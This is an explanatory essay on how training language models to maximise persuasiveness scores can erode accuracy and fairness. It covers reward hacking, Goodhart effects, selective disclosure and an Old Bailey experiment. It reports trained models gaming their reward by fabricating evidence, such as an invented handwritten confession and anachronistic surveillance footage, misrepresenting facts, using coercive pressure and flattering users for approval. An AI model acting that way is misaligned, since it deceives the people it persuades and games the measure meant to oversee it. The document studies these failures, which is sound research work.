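# How training AI to be persuasive departs from truth and fairness

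## What a persuasiveness score is and how a model is trained on it

Persuasion training adjusts a language model, a program that generates text one word after another, so that its messages change people's minds more effectively. Developers score each message by its effect, such as how far a listener's belief moved or which of two sales pitches a customer preferred, and adjust the model until its messages score higher. A false message can score as high as a true one if it has the same effect on its audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained a model on the reactions of simulated customers, after which its pitch for a watch case mentioned a "soft and flexible silicone material" that does not appear in the product description.

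The persuader is the model that tries to change someone's mind, and the receiver is the person or model whose belief, choice or approval it tries to win. A persuasiveness score is any number used to reward the persuader for its effect on the receiver. In many experiments the receiver is a second language model playing a juror or a shopper, because training takes thousands of reactions and collecting them from people is slow and expensive.

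The persuader's makers usually want more than that effect. A shop wants customers to keep what they buy, and a public health agency wants people to believe true things. These goals are hard to compute, so developers train on a measurable stand-in, the proxy objective. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, split the problem into three layers (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots). The top layer is correctness, as experts without a time limit would establish it. The second is the approval of an ordinary evaluator who has a few minutes. The third is an automatic imitation of that approval, fast enough to compute many thousands of times. Training raises this third measure, which shares the evaluator's blind spots.

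Divergence occurs when a model's persuasiveness score rises while its accuracy or fairness stays flat or falls. A model that makes more false claims without becoming more persuasive has not diverged. Researchers often classify divergence as reward hacking, which means optimising a proxy at the expense of the goal it stands in for.

### Four kinds of score

The most direct measure of persuasiveness is belief shift. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, represent the receiver's belief in the persuader's position as a number between 0 and 1, and subtract the belief before the first message from the belief after the last. If a juror starts out 10% convinced of a defendant's guilt and ends up 90% convinced, the persuader scores 0.8. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational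 AI*, measured belief shift in people. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and were compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, to account for where opinion would have stood anyway. Other measures are coarser. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, use seven steps from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", and the main reward in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) runs from +3 if the receiver accepts a proposal to −3 if it refuses.

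None of these scores accounts for whether the receiver moved toward the truth. Moving a juror by 0.8 toward convicting an innocent man earns the same reward as moving a juror by 0.8 toward convicting a guilty one. When the receivers are simulated, a persuader can also score well by finding what moves models, which may or may not move people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgments of persuasive arguments with records of whether real people had changed their minds, and every model agreed only slightly with the records. The models gave more weight than people did to on-topic wording and signs of credibility, and less to novelty and emotion.

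Most chatbots are trained on a score that measures approval. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), and any confidence above 50% counted as approval. An error that takes longer than three minutes to find therefore doesn't lower the model's score. Approval from users of a live product is even weaker evidence of a good answer, because it records only that they were pleased at that moment, and bad advice can please them. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot partly on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply, which they do for about one message in a thousand. Their most strongly optimised version collected 28% more hearts in a live test. Too much of this training produced closing lines such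 as "Bye! Sending Love!", since people tend to leave hearts when a conversation ends warmly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), also from Meta, describes a similar pattern with the thumbs-up button. Users skip it when the model asks a useful clarifying question and press it at the goodbye, where flattery is common. The developers concluded that such signals were unsuitable for direct optimisation.

A receiver can express a preference without a scale by reading two messages and picking one. The drawback is that one message always wins, even if both exaggerate. El and Zou's simulated customers chose between pitches without seeing the product description, so they could not tell that the mention of silicone had been added.

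The last kind of score, a judge's verdict, is not guaranteed to follow the truth, even though the judge's task is to decide who is right. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a weaker model judged a stronger model's solutions to mathematics problems (RLAIF is the variant of RLHF in which an AI supplies the feedback). The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in favour, so six votes out of eight gave 0.75. The researchers could track accuracy separately because a computer can check the answers to mathematics problems. Without a critic to argue against the solutions, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. A judge can reward only what it can work out from the arguments it sees, and some experiments deliberately limit how much that is. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*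 (2025), the debaters could read the source text but the judge could not.

### How a score changes a model

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. Training changes the weights so that some texts become more probable and others less. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual method in three steps: train the model on examples, build a second model that predicts human preferences, then train the first model to produce text that the second scores highly. Persuasion researchers use one or more of these steps.

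To see what the parts do, suppose a model writes pitches for the watch case, and one pitch in fifty names a material the model had no information about. Suppose also that customers like hearing about materials.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect persuasive messages and train the model to be more likely to produce text like them. Hackenburg and colleagues used 9,270 highly persuasive conversations for this. The score is used only once, to choose the examples, but the model learns to imitate everything in them. If successful pitches mention invented materials more often than pitches in general do, the model will learn to invent materials more often.

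Best-of-n selection requires a reward model, which predicts a human reaction so that nobody has to ask a human each time. Hackenburg and colleagues trained theirs on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a participant's belief would move. At each turn of a new conversation, the persuader generated 12 candidate replies (20 in a later study), and the participant received the one with the highest predicted effect. As Lambert points out, this procedure does not change the model's weights, but it can still change what people read by a large factor. If the model writing the pitches invented a material in one of every fifty, and the reward model always ranked such a pitch first, the customer would see an invented material about 22% of the time with 12 candidates and about 33% of the time with 20.

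Rejection fine-tuning combines the two methods. The model writes several replies to each prompt, and the developers score them and fine-tune the model on the best ones. In Lambert's worked example, the first prompt has four replies scoring 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the first reply is kept. Developers can also keep the highest-scoring replies across all prompts. In the same example, this means keeping two replies from one prompt and none from another, whose best reply scored only 0.6. A product that is hard to sell honestly might therefore contribute nothing to the training set. El and Zou generated two pitches per product and kept the one that most of the simulated customers preferred.

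Because this method does change the weights, its effects can compound. If 22% of the kept pitches contain an invented material, as in the earlier example, and the model learns to imitate those pitches perfectly, each candidate in the next round has a 22% chance of containing an invention, up from 2%. With 12 candidates to choose from, about 95% of that round's winners would contain one. This is an upper limit on speed, because real reward models don't always favor the pitch with an invention and real imitation is less exact. But it shows how a rare habit could become the normal one in two rounds without anyone asking for it.

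Reinforcement learning repeats the loop of attempt, score and adjustment in many small steps. Wei and colleagues used a common version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and the algorithm compares each attempt with the group's average. Suppose four attempts shift a receiver's belief by 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2. The average is 0.4, so the algorithm makes the third attempt more probable and the two weakest less probable. If the third attempt included an invented fact, the invention also becomes more probable, whether or not it helped persuade the receiver. El and Zou describe this as a general weakness of such rewards, because a message may have both helpful and harmful parts, and a single score for the whole message does not separate them.

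In the main experiment by Wei and colleagues, the full reward was the belief shift plus a small bonus for correct formatting, with no term that referred to the evidence. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, as Han and colleagues did, but this limits how much the model changes, while the score still determines the direction. Imitation keeps a model close to messages someone has already collected. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen tactics that appeared in no example, if the model happens to produce them and they increase the reward.

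### Accuracy and fairness

Accuracy is the extent to which the persuader's factual claims are correct. Hackenburg and colleagues first counted the checkable claims in each conversation, which they call information density. A model with web search then rated every claim from 0 to 100, and claims rated above 50 counted as accurate. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. For tasks with a single right answer, accuracy is the share of answers that are right. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as right, is also useful for these tasks.

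A persuader can depart from the evidence it was given in two ways. A fabrication is a claim with no basis in that evidence, like the claim that the case is silicone, and it counts as a fabrication even if the case really is silicone. A misrepresentation distorts the evidence, as when a description says "water-resistant" and the pitch says "waterproof".

Fairness needs more care, since people use the word for at least three things.

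A message is fair to the evidence if it leaves nothing important out. Suppose a watch case has 1,000 reviews: 400 give it five stars, and 600 give it one star because it cracked. A pitch could read: "It comes in nine colours. It ships the next day. Four hundred buyers gave it five stars." A fact-checker going claim by claim would find no errors, but the buyer would still come away with a wrong idea of the case. Cheng and You study this kind of persuasion, in which the persuader chooses what to reveal and what to withhold without stating anything false, and they note that partial disclosure often persuades better than telling everything.

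Selective truth is also hard to classify under the standard definitions. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion, which appeals openly to reason and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that works by producing false beliefs. The paper gives the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation.

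Fairness to the opposing side means holding both sides to the same standards. A campaign leaflet that calls its own candidate's donors "supporters" and the rival's donors "special interests" is unfair even if it names all the donors correctly. El and Zou's untrained model called the candidate a "defender of our Constitution", while one of their trained models wrote of "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". Neither phrase contains much that can be fact-checked.

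Fairness to the receiver means not exploiting their weaknesses. Wei and colleagues look for coercive strategies such as threats, creating dependency and impersonating an authority. Telling an anxious teenager that classmates laugh at scratched watches would be a similar strategy, and the claim might well be true. A score could in principle take this into account. The reward formula in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* allows a question about how pressured the receiver feels, with points for lowering the pressure, but the experiments used only positively worded questions.

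### Training a model and instructing it

A model can also be persuasive because someone told it to be. Jones and Bergen write that a language model's persuasive or deceptive text may come from examples in the text it first learned from, rewards during later training, or instructions in the conversation. An instruction such as "Be as persuasive as you can" doesn't change the model's weights, and its effect ends with the conversation.

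Training a model to persuade and instructing it to persuade provide different evidence about accuracy. If a model makes more false claims when told to persuade, the result reflects habits it already had. To measure the effect of training on a persuasiveness score, researchers have to compare the same model with and without that training, under the same instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues could do this because they also told their untrained models to persuade.

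Some methods fall between training and a one-off instruction. Best-of-n selection uses a score to choose each reply but leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* uses the score to select prompts, which compete in debates. The weaker half are dropped, and a model writes new variants of the rest. Because both methods select for a high score, they bear on divergence from truth and fairness in a way that a one-off instruction does not. The clearest contrast is an arm of the Hackenburg study in which the researchers explicitly told a model to use fabricated information. Any extra falsehoods there came from that instruction, since no score had selected for them.

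## Why the most persuasive message need not be true or fair

Selecting messages for persuasiveness lowers their accuracy only if more persuasive messages tend to be less accurate. If they tend to be more accurate, selection raises accuracy.

### The selection formula

Suppose a model writes many candidate replies to one prompt. Let S be a reply's persuasiveness score and V its accuracy, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Assume that S and V are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve and average accuracy changes linearly with the score. The slope of that line is the correlation r, a number between −1 and 1, so replies with score S have an average accuracy of r × S.

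Write Mₙ for the average value of the highest of n random draws from a standard bell curve. Under best-of-n selection, the reply that the receiver reads has an average score of Mₙ, so:

average accuracy of the chosen reply = r × Mₙ

Mₙ is about 0.56 for two candidates, 1.63 for 12, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. With 12 candidates, a correlation of −0.1 lowers accuracy by about 0.16 standard deviations, and a correlation of +0.1 raises it by the same amount. If the candidates average 75 out of 100 for accuracy, with a standard deviation of 10, the replies the receiver reads would average 73.4 with the negative correlation and 76.6 with the positive one. Few people would notice a correlation of 0.1 on a scatter plot. With a correlation of −0.5, the average would drop to about 67.

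Adding candidates makes a modest difference, because Mₙ never exceeds √(2 log n). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this bound in a similar model, where the score is a reply's true quality plus an error. Selecting by this score loses a fixed share of the gain from a perfect score, but still improves quality because the score partly measures it. A persuasiveness score isn't designed to measure accuracy, so r need not be positive.

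The same r matters when developers use the score to change the model's weights. If a developer repeatedly fine-tunes the model on its winning replies, each round shifts average accuracy by another r × Mₙ, as long as the spread of replies and the correlation stay the same (in practice the spread usually narrows). In reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength λ for drifting from the starting model, training aims to multiply each reply's original probability by exp(score/λ) and rescale the results so that they add up to one (*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, 2026). With bell curves, this raises the average score by 1/λ and changes average accuracy by r/λ, so a weaker penalty makes the change in accuracy larger without changing its sign.

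The correlation between persuasiveness and accuracy can depend on which replies are included. Across many products, the persuasive pitches may well be the accurate ones, since good products are easy to sell honestly. But best-of-n selection compares pitches for the same product, and among those the most persuasive could still be the least accurate. An experimenter who pools the pitches for all products could therefore measure a positive r and still find that selection reduces accuracy.

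The main thing to learn from the experiments is therefore the sign of r, measured among replies to the same prompt.

### Where the straight line bends

The formula assumes that score and accuracy are related in the same way among the highest-scoring replies as among ordinary ones. A rare but very effective falsehood breaks this assumption. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are common, with a probability of 49% each and true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and a quality of only 0.4, but it scores highest because it has a feature that the score wrongly rewards. The better of the two common outputs scores higher than the other, and score and quality are positively correlated overall. Applying best-of-n selection to these numbers gives the following.

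| Candidates | Chance that the rare output wins | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 12 | 22% | 0.79 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.73 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

With 20 candidates, this system's output is slightly worse than with no selection, but a developer who tested it with four would conclude that the score worked well.

Failures of this kind are instances of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Embedded Agency* (2019), following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, describes four mechanisms behind the law, two of which are relevant here. Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, which means an r between 0 and 1 in the formula. For example, a basketball team that picks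 players by height alone will get decent players, but not the best ones. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases so unusual that the old correlation no longer holds, as happens in the table.

How bad the extremes can get depends on the gap between the score and the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the gap follows a bell curve, the correlation between score and goal weakens only slowly as the score rises. If very large gaps are more common than a bell curve allows, the score can become negatively correlated with the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the result also depends on how the gap varies with the goal. In one of its examples, large gaps are more likely where the goal is low, and pushing the score up drives the goal toward zero. Persuasion could easily work like this, since a persuader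 with poor facts has more reason to rely on something else.

None of this makes a decline inevitable. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a score equal to true quality plus a constant is wrong about every output but completely safe to select on, because it ranks the outputs correctly. Accuracy can also stay flat while the score rises. In one case Wahi reports, an automatically revised prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge model passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had picked up vocabulary that made the judge more likely to pass an explanation, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a narrower term, overoptimisation, for the range in which a higher score goes with strictly lower quality. In the table, that range begins after four candidates.

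### A formal definition of reward hacking

For years, researchers discussed reward hacking mainly through examples, such as a boat in a racing game that circled to collect power-ups instead of following the course. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It starts from a set of policies, where a policy is a complete rule for behaviour (for a chatbot, one setting of its weights). A proxy and a true goal are hackable if switching from one policy in the set to another can improve the proxy while worsening the goal.

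Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it is unhackable, meaning that no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worse for the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would be better off with those two clean. Leaving something out of a reward can therefore be harmless, depending on how much the omitted parts are worth together.

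Their main theorem sets a much stricter condition. It covers all policies, including those that choose randomly between actions, as language models do. Over this set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does, or if either the proxy or the true goal gives every policy the same reward.

Training a model to be more persuasive can make it less accurate on average, even if more accurate messages always score as more persuasive. Suppose three pitches have accuracies of 0, 0.5 and 1, and persuasiveness scores of 0, 0.9 and 1. A model that writes the best pitch 60% of the time and the worst one 40% of the time averages 0.6 on both measures. If training turns it into a model that always writes the middle pitch, its average persuasiveness rises to 0.9 and its average accuracy falls to 0.5.

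By contrast, Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite list of policies always has some useful unhackable proxy, provided the policies don't all behave alike. They also acknowledged that their definition is strict, arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. With the three pitches, for example, best-of-n selection would always pick the most accurate pitch available, so accuracy would go up even though the proxy counts as hackable.

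Later definitions take the starting model into account. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers only proxies that correlate with the true goal under the starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) defines a proxy as hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true goal than the starting policy did. The score in the table is hackable by this test, since a model that maximised it would always write the rare output, which has a quality of 0.4, while the starting model averages 0.74. A persuasiveness score with a negative r falls outside the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, because it was never a reasonable target for anyone who wanted accuracy.

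*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) goes further. It analyses policy gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes GRPO, and proves that some errors that change the ranking of policies are harmless or even helpful. Errors that leave the ranking intact can still slow training. The 2022 theorem is best read as ruling out a general guarantee. Whether a given persuasiveness score damages accuracy depends on which messages the model can produce and how receivers react to them.

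### What makes r negative or positive

A persuader has a limited number of true facts that support its side. Suppose the watch case has three real selling points and a pitch has room for six claims. The model can stop at three, fill the space with facts that no customer cares about, or make up more selling points. If customers respond to the number of appealing claims, pitches with made-up claims will win more often.

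Invented facts are also easier to tailor to the customer. The model can't change what the case is made of, even if that doesn't persuade a particular customer, but it can invent a fact that would. If the customer climbs mountains, the model can write that the case survived a fall from a cliff.

If receivers catch false claims often enough, making them lowers the average score. Suppose a false claim adds g to the belief shift if the receiver doesn't notice it and subtracts L if the receiver does, which happens with probability c. On average, the claim raises the score only if (1 − c) × g is greater than c × L, which means that c must be below g/(g + L). If g is 0.1 and L is 0.3, the chance of detection must be below 25%. El and Zou's simulated customers had no product description, so they could notice an invented material only if it sounded implausible, and c was probably close to zero.

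Anything that raises c or L pushes r upward. c is higher when receivers have the time and tools to check claims, or when an informed opponent can point out errors, which is the idea behind debate. A reputation raises L, because a seller caught lying also loses later sales. These later losses affect training only if developers measure the score late enough to include them. A belief rating taken at the end of a conversation leaves out the customer who returns the case a week later.

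The sign of r can also differ by topic. A persuader usually has more real evidence for a true claim than for a false one, so r may be positive when the claim is true and negative when it is false. These could cancel out, leaving an average near zero across a whole experiment.

Wei and colleagues provide some evidence on the sign of r. They correlated each of 42 persuasion strategies with a simulated juror's final belief, after adjusting for differences between court cases and between experimental set-ups. Inventing evidence and misrepresenting it had some of the strongest positive correlations, but logical appeals also correlated positively. These correlations are based on whether a tactic was present, so they don't measure r directly, but they suggest that both honest and dishonest tactics can lead to a high score. With real people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accuracy fell when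 a persuasion reward model chose the replies, as one would expect if r were negative.

### A prosecutor who never lies

A persuader can also mislead without any loss of accuracy. The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to get the verdict right and convicts if the probability of guilt is 50% or more. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run and whom to subpoena, and must then report the full result truthfully. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

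Suppose 300 of 1,000 defendants are guilty. Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because a 30% probability of guilt is too low to convict. If the investigation is perfect, the judge convicts the 300 guilty defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a test that flags every guilty defendant and some innocent ones.

Let x be the share of innocent defendants whom the test flags. The flagged group then contains 300 guilty people and 700x innocent people, and the judge will convict a flagged defendant if

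300 / (300 + 700x) ≥ 0.5

This holds as long as 700x is no more than 300, so the largest possible x is 3/7. At that value the test flags 300 innocent people along with the 300 guilty, and the judge convicts 600 of the 1,000. The other 400 defendants, all innocent, go free. In the model, the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is exactly 50%; if the judge needed slightly more, the prosecutor would flag slightly fewer innocent people.

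The prosecutor has doubled the number of convictions without making a false statement, but the investigation has not made the judge's decisions more accurate. The judge could have acquitted everyone and been right in 700 cases. With the investigation, the judge is right about 300 guilty and 400 innocent defendants, which is also 700. The prosecutor was unfair to the evidence in choosing a test that does not separate 300 innocent people from the guilty when a better test was available.

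The judge's average belief doesn't change either. It goes to 50% in six cases out of ten and to zero in the other four, which averages to the original 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the average stays the same for any investigation if the receiver updates by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The prosecutor gains only because the judge's decision changes when belief reaches a threshold. If the prosecutor were rewarded for shifting this judge's belief instead, the average reward would be zero. An average belief shift above zero therefore means that the receivers started with beliefs that didn't match the real proportions, or that they didn't fully allow for the persuader's motives.

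Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication would give the prosecutor more than this, as long as the judge reasons in the same way. A judge who took every flag as proof of guilt would be far easier to exploit, because the prosecutor could get everyone convicted by using a test that flagged everyone.

The training set-up that Cheng and You base on this theory gives the receiver less protection than the judge has in the original example. The judge knows the rule that produces the flags and can work out how much evidence a flag provides. Cheng and You's persuader learns the truth before it writes, and their receiver sees the message without being told the rule that produced it.

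### When withholding fails

By contrast, an older result in economics shows that a sceptical receiver can make a persuader reveal all the facts, if the persuader already has them and cannot lie about them. Economists call this unraveling.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a box of zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may say as much or as little as he likes, as long as it is true. If the label reads "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with more could have written a higher number and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty. Since buyers will pay only for the smallest number of apples the label allows, the seller does best by stating the true number. Grossman assumed that buyer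 and seller would never meet again, so the result doesn't depend on reputation.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of several facts but cannot misreport them. If the buyer treats every omission as bad news, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase.

The result depends on several conditions:

- Every claim is cheap to state and cheap to verify, so lying doesn't pay. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's boast of being the best in the world.
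- Buyer and seller agree on which facts are favourable. More apples are better for everyone, but a buyer may not know whether a missing detail about a phone's battery would be good or bad news.
- The receiver knows that the persuader has the information. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's tests are sometimes inconclusive. A seller with bad results can then stay silent and pass for one with no results.
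- The receiver can take in everything. Milgrom showed that if a buyer can absorb only a few facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. The watch-case pitch that left out the one-star reviews fits this description.
- The receiver assumes the worst about anything left unsaid.

Even where the other conditions hold, people often fail to meet the last one. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unraveling in a laboratory game. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and on average they correctly predicted how receivers would respond. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. A simulated receiver may never get that feedback. Cheng and You train the persuader over many rounds while the receiver's weights stay fixed, so the persuader can learn from the receiver's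 credulity, which training does nothing to reduce.

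## Training a model prosecutor on a juror's belief

To tell whether a persuader invents facts, a researcher needs a complete list of the facts it started with. Wei and colleagues took such lists from old criminal trials. They trained small language models to act as prosecutors, rewarded them for raising a model juror's belief that the defendant was guilty, and checked the prosecutors' claims against the evidence. The juror's weights stayed fixed, so only the prosecutors could learn.

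### The courtroom game

The trials come from the published proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, which cover 1674 to 1913. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turned them into games by having a language model split each transcript into separate items of evidence. One of their examples is the January 1800 trial of George Gowens, which ended in acquittal. Ann Griffiths testified that Gowens knocked her down and tore a twenty-shilling note from her hand. The items also include her answers about whether she had been drunk, so the prosecutor in the game also has evidence that weakens the case.

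Wei and colleagues used 1,121 of these games for training and 100 for testing. The persuader argues for conviction whatever verdict the real court reached. Most experiments used two open models from Alibaba as persuaders, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which have about 4 and 8 billion weights. The juror was a larger model from the same family, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

Each game has three rounds. In each round, the persuader reads the evidence and any earlier replies from the juror, reasons in private, and writes an argument of about 500 words. The juror answers with a probability of guilt, an explanation, and a decision to convict or acquit. A neutral juror starts at a probability of 0.5. A stubborn juror starts at 0.1 and is told to require overwhelming, corroborated evidence. After the third round, the persuader receives a reward equal to the shift in the juror's belief plus 0.1 times a score for correct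 formatting. Training ran for 100 steps of GRPO.

The researchers told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented. They told the juror that the prosecutor might hold evidence back, but that whatever it did reveal "is always true". The juror never saw the evidence list, so it couldn't check whether an exhibit was invented, and it had been told to believe whatever it was shown. This put the chance of detection close to zero in the earlier formula for when a false claim is worth making.

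### More belief and more inventions

Against the stubborn juror, training raised the average belief shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. The largest possible shift was 0.9. After training, the juror ended games 96% convinced of the defendant's guilt on average, so it can have finished at 50% or below in at most 8 of every 100 games.

Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The 4B model fabricated something in 73% of games after training against the neutral juror, and in nearly all games after training against the stubborn one. The number of different misaligned tactics per game rose by only a little over 25%, but that measure counts each tactic once per game, no matter how many times the prosecutor uses it.

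The trial of George Ackerman and David Gutteridge, accused of stealing a sailor's clothes, shows how a juror's explanation can in effect describe the evidence worth inventing. In the first round, the trained 4B model argued mostly from real evidence, such as a constable's discovery of the clothes under a bed. The juror's belief rose from 0.10 to 0.45, and the juror explained that it still had no eyewitness to the theft and no confession. In the second round, the model invented a confession, a note in Gutteridge's handwriting that read "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also invented footage from a pub's surveillance camera, timed to the minute, although the trial took place no later than 1913.

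After training, both models also fabricated substantially more in two settings they had not been trained on, and the 8B model's count more than doubled. In one setting, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, using five features such as a garage or a quiet street. In the other, a nutritionist advises a tired patient, using five claims about energy, three of which are true. The nutrition test is narrow because all 28 of its games use the same five claims, but the house test has 211 different combinations of features.

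### Which tactics count as misaligned

Wei and colleagues classified the persuaders' behaviour using 42 tactics adapted from an earlier taxonomy. They treat 31 as acceptable, including logical appeals, expert endorsement, storytelling and compliments. Of the 11 misaligned tactics, four distort the facts: false information (their label for fabrication), misrepresentation, false promises and rumours. The other seven put pressure on the receiver: belief coercion, social punishment, impersonating an authority, creating dependency, misstating the rules of the decision, discouragement and threats.

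The line between the two groups is debatable. The acceptable tactics include time pressure, claims of scarcity and priming, which by the list's own definition often works unconsciously. Many people would call these manipulation, but a model that learned to rely on them would be counted as using acceptable tactics. Belief coercion, in the other group, covers any statement of what probability or verdict the juror ought to reach, such as "I urge you to update your belief", even though human prosecutors routinely ask juries to convict. The increase in belief coercion is therefore weaker evidence that the model became unfair to the juror than the increase in fabrication is that it became inaccurate.

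The list of tactics doesn't include leaving out evidence. Ackerman's wife testified that she had carried the bag into the front room herself and didn't know how it got to the back room. The trained model mentioned her testimony in its private reasoning, then left it out of its opening argument. The game's rules allow this, because choosing what to reveal is the prosecutor's job. But this means the experiment measures accuracy much better than it measures fairness to the evidence.

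### What went with a more convinced juror

The correlations between tactics and belief mentioned earlier bear on whether fabrication increased because it worked on the juror. Wei and colleagues calculated them from 8,800 games, in which the two starting models each played all 100 test cases against the stubborn juror under 44 different prompts. These were the standard prompt, one that defined all 42 tactics and banned the misaligned ones, and 42 that each permitted a single tactic.

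Some cases have stronger evidence than others, and some prompts lead to better arguments, so the researchers adjusted for both. Suppose the juror's final belief averages 0.55 overall, but is 0.10 higher on one case and 0.05 higher under one prompt. A game on that case with that prompt should end at about 0.70. If it ends at 0.80, it counts as +0.10. They made the same adjustment to the record of whether a tactic appeared, then correlated the two adjusted values.

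Belief coercion, fabrication and misrepresentation all ranked near the top, and training increased these three tactics the most. Among the acceptable tactics, logical appeals and anchoring (offering an early piece of information as a reference point) had clearly positive correlations.

A correlation of this kind shows that, on comparable cases and prompts, games with the tactic tended to end with a more convinced juror. It doesn't show that the tactic did the convincing, because an argument with an invented confession, for example, may also be more specific and confident in other ways. The persuader also sees the juror's belief after every round, so that belief can affect which tactics it uses. In a forgery case, the trained 8B model saw that the juror was already at 0.92 before it wrote the coercive sentence that the probability of guilt was "98% or higher". For fabrication, the bias could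 run in the opposite direction. If models invent evidence mainly when a juror resists, as in the case of the stolen clothes, the correlation will understate how much the inventions help.

The adjustment also throws away the part of the data that most resembles an experiment. The researchers had assigned tactics through the prompts, so they could have compared the juror's average belief under "use only threats" with its average under "use only logic". Subtracting each prompt's average removes that comparison and leaves the chance variation in which tactics turned up. (The comparison would have been rough anyway, since models don't reliably obey such instructions.)

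It is less obvious why training favoured dishonest tactics if honest ones also went with high beliefs. Wei and colleagues point out that the reward doesn't distinguish between them, so training can strengthen whichever successful behaviour is easiest to discover. Another possible reason is that the prosecutor makes logical appeals in almost every argument before training, so it has little room to add more, but it can keep inventing exhibits. It didn't always need to invent evidence to persuade the juror. A version of the 4B model trained with a penalty for misaligned tactics argued mainly from the real evidence in the clothes case and brought the juror's belief to 0.82 by the second round.

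### Did the model know it was inventing?

A person lies by asserting something they believe to be false, and Wei and colleagues tested whether the trained models do the same. They count a fabrication as deception if the model recognises that the evidence doesn't support the claim, and as hallucination if it doesn't.

The researchers took 100 fabricated claims from each of three stages of training (the start, step 50 and step 100) and asked the model at each stage to judge all three sets. In the direct version of the test, the model saw the case, the evidence and the claim, and had to say whether the claim was a true fact about the case. In the in-role version, it also saw the trial up to just before the fabrication. A judge then interrupted with the same question and required a truthful answer for the court record. The error rate was the share of fabrications that the model accepted as true.

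Claims from later in training were easier to recognise, perhaps because a handwritten confession is a more blatant addition than a small wrong detail. But on any given set of claims, later versions of the model made more errors than earlier ones. The model also had consistently higher error rates when playing the prosecutor than when questioned directly.

"Lying" is the wrong word for claims that a model affirms even when questioned directly. Training doesn't require a lie either. If an argument with an invented confession scores highly, GRPO makes that argument more probable, whether or not the model represents the confession as invented.

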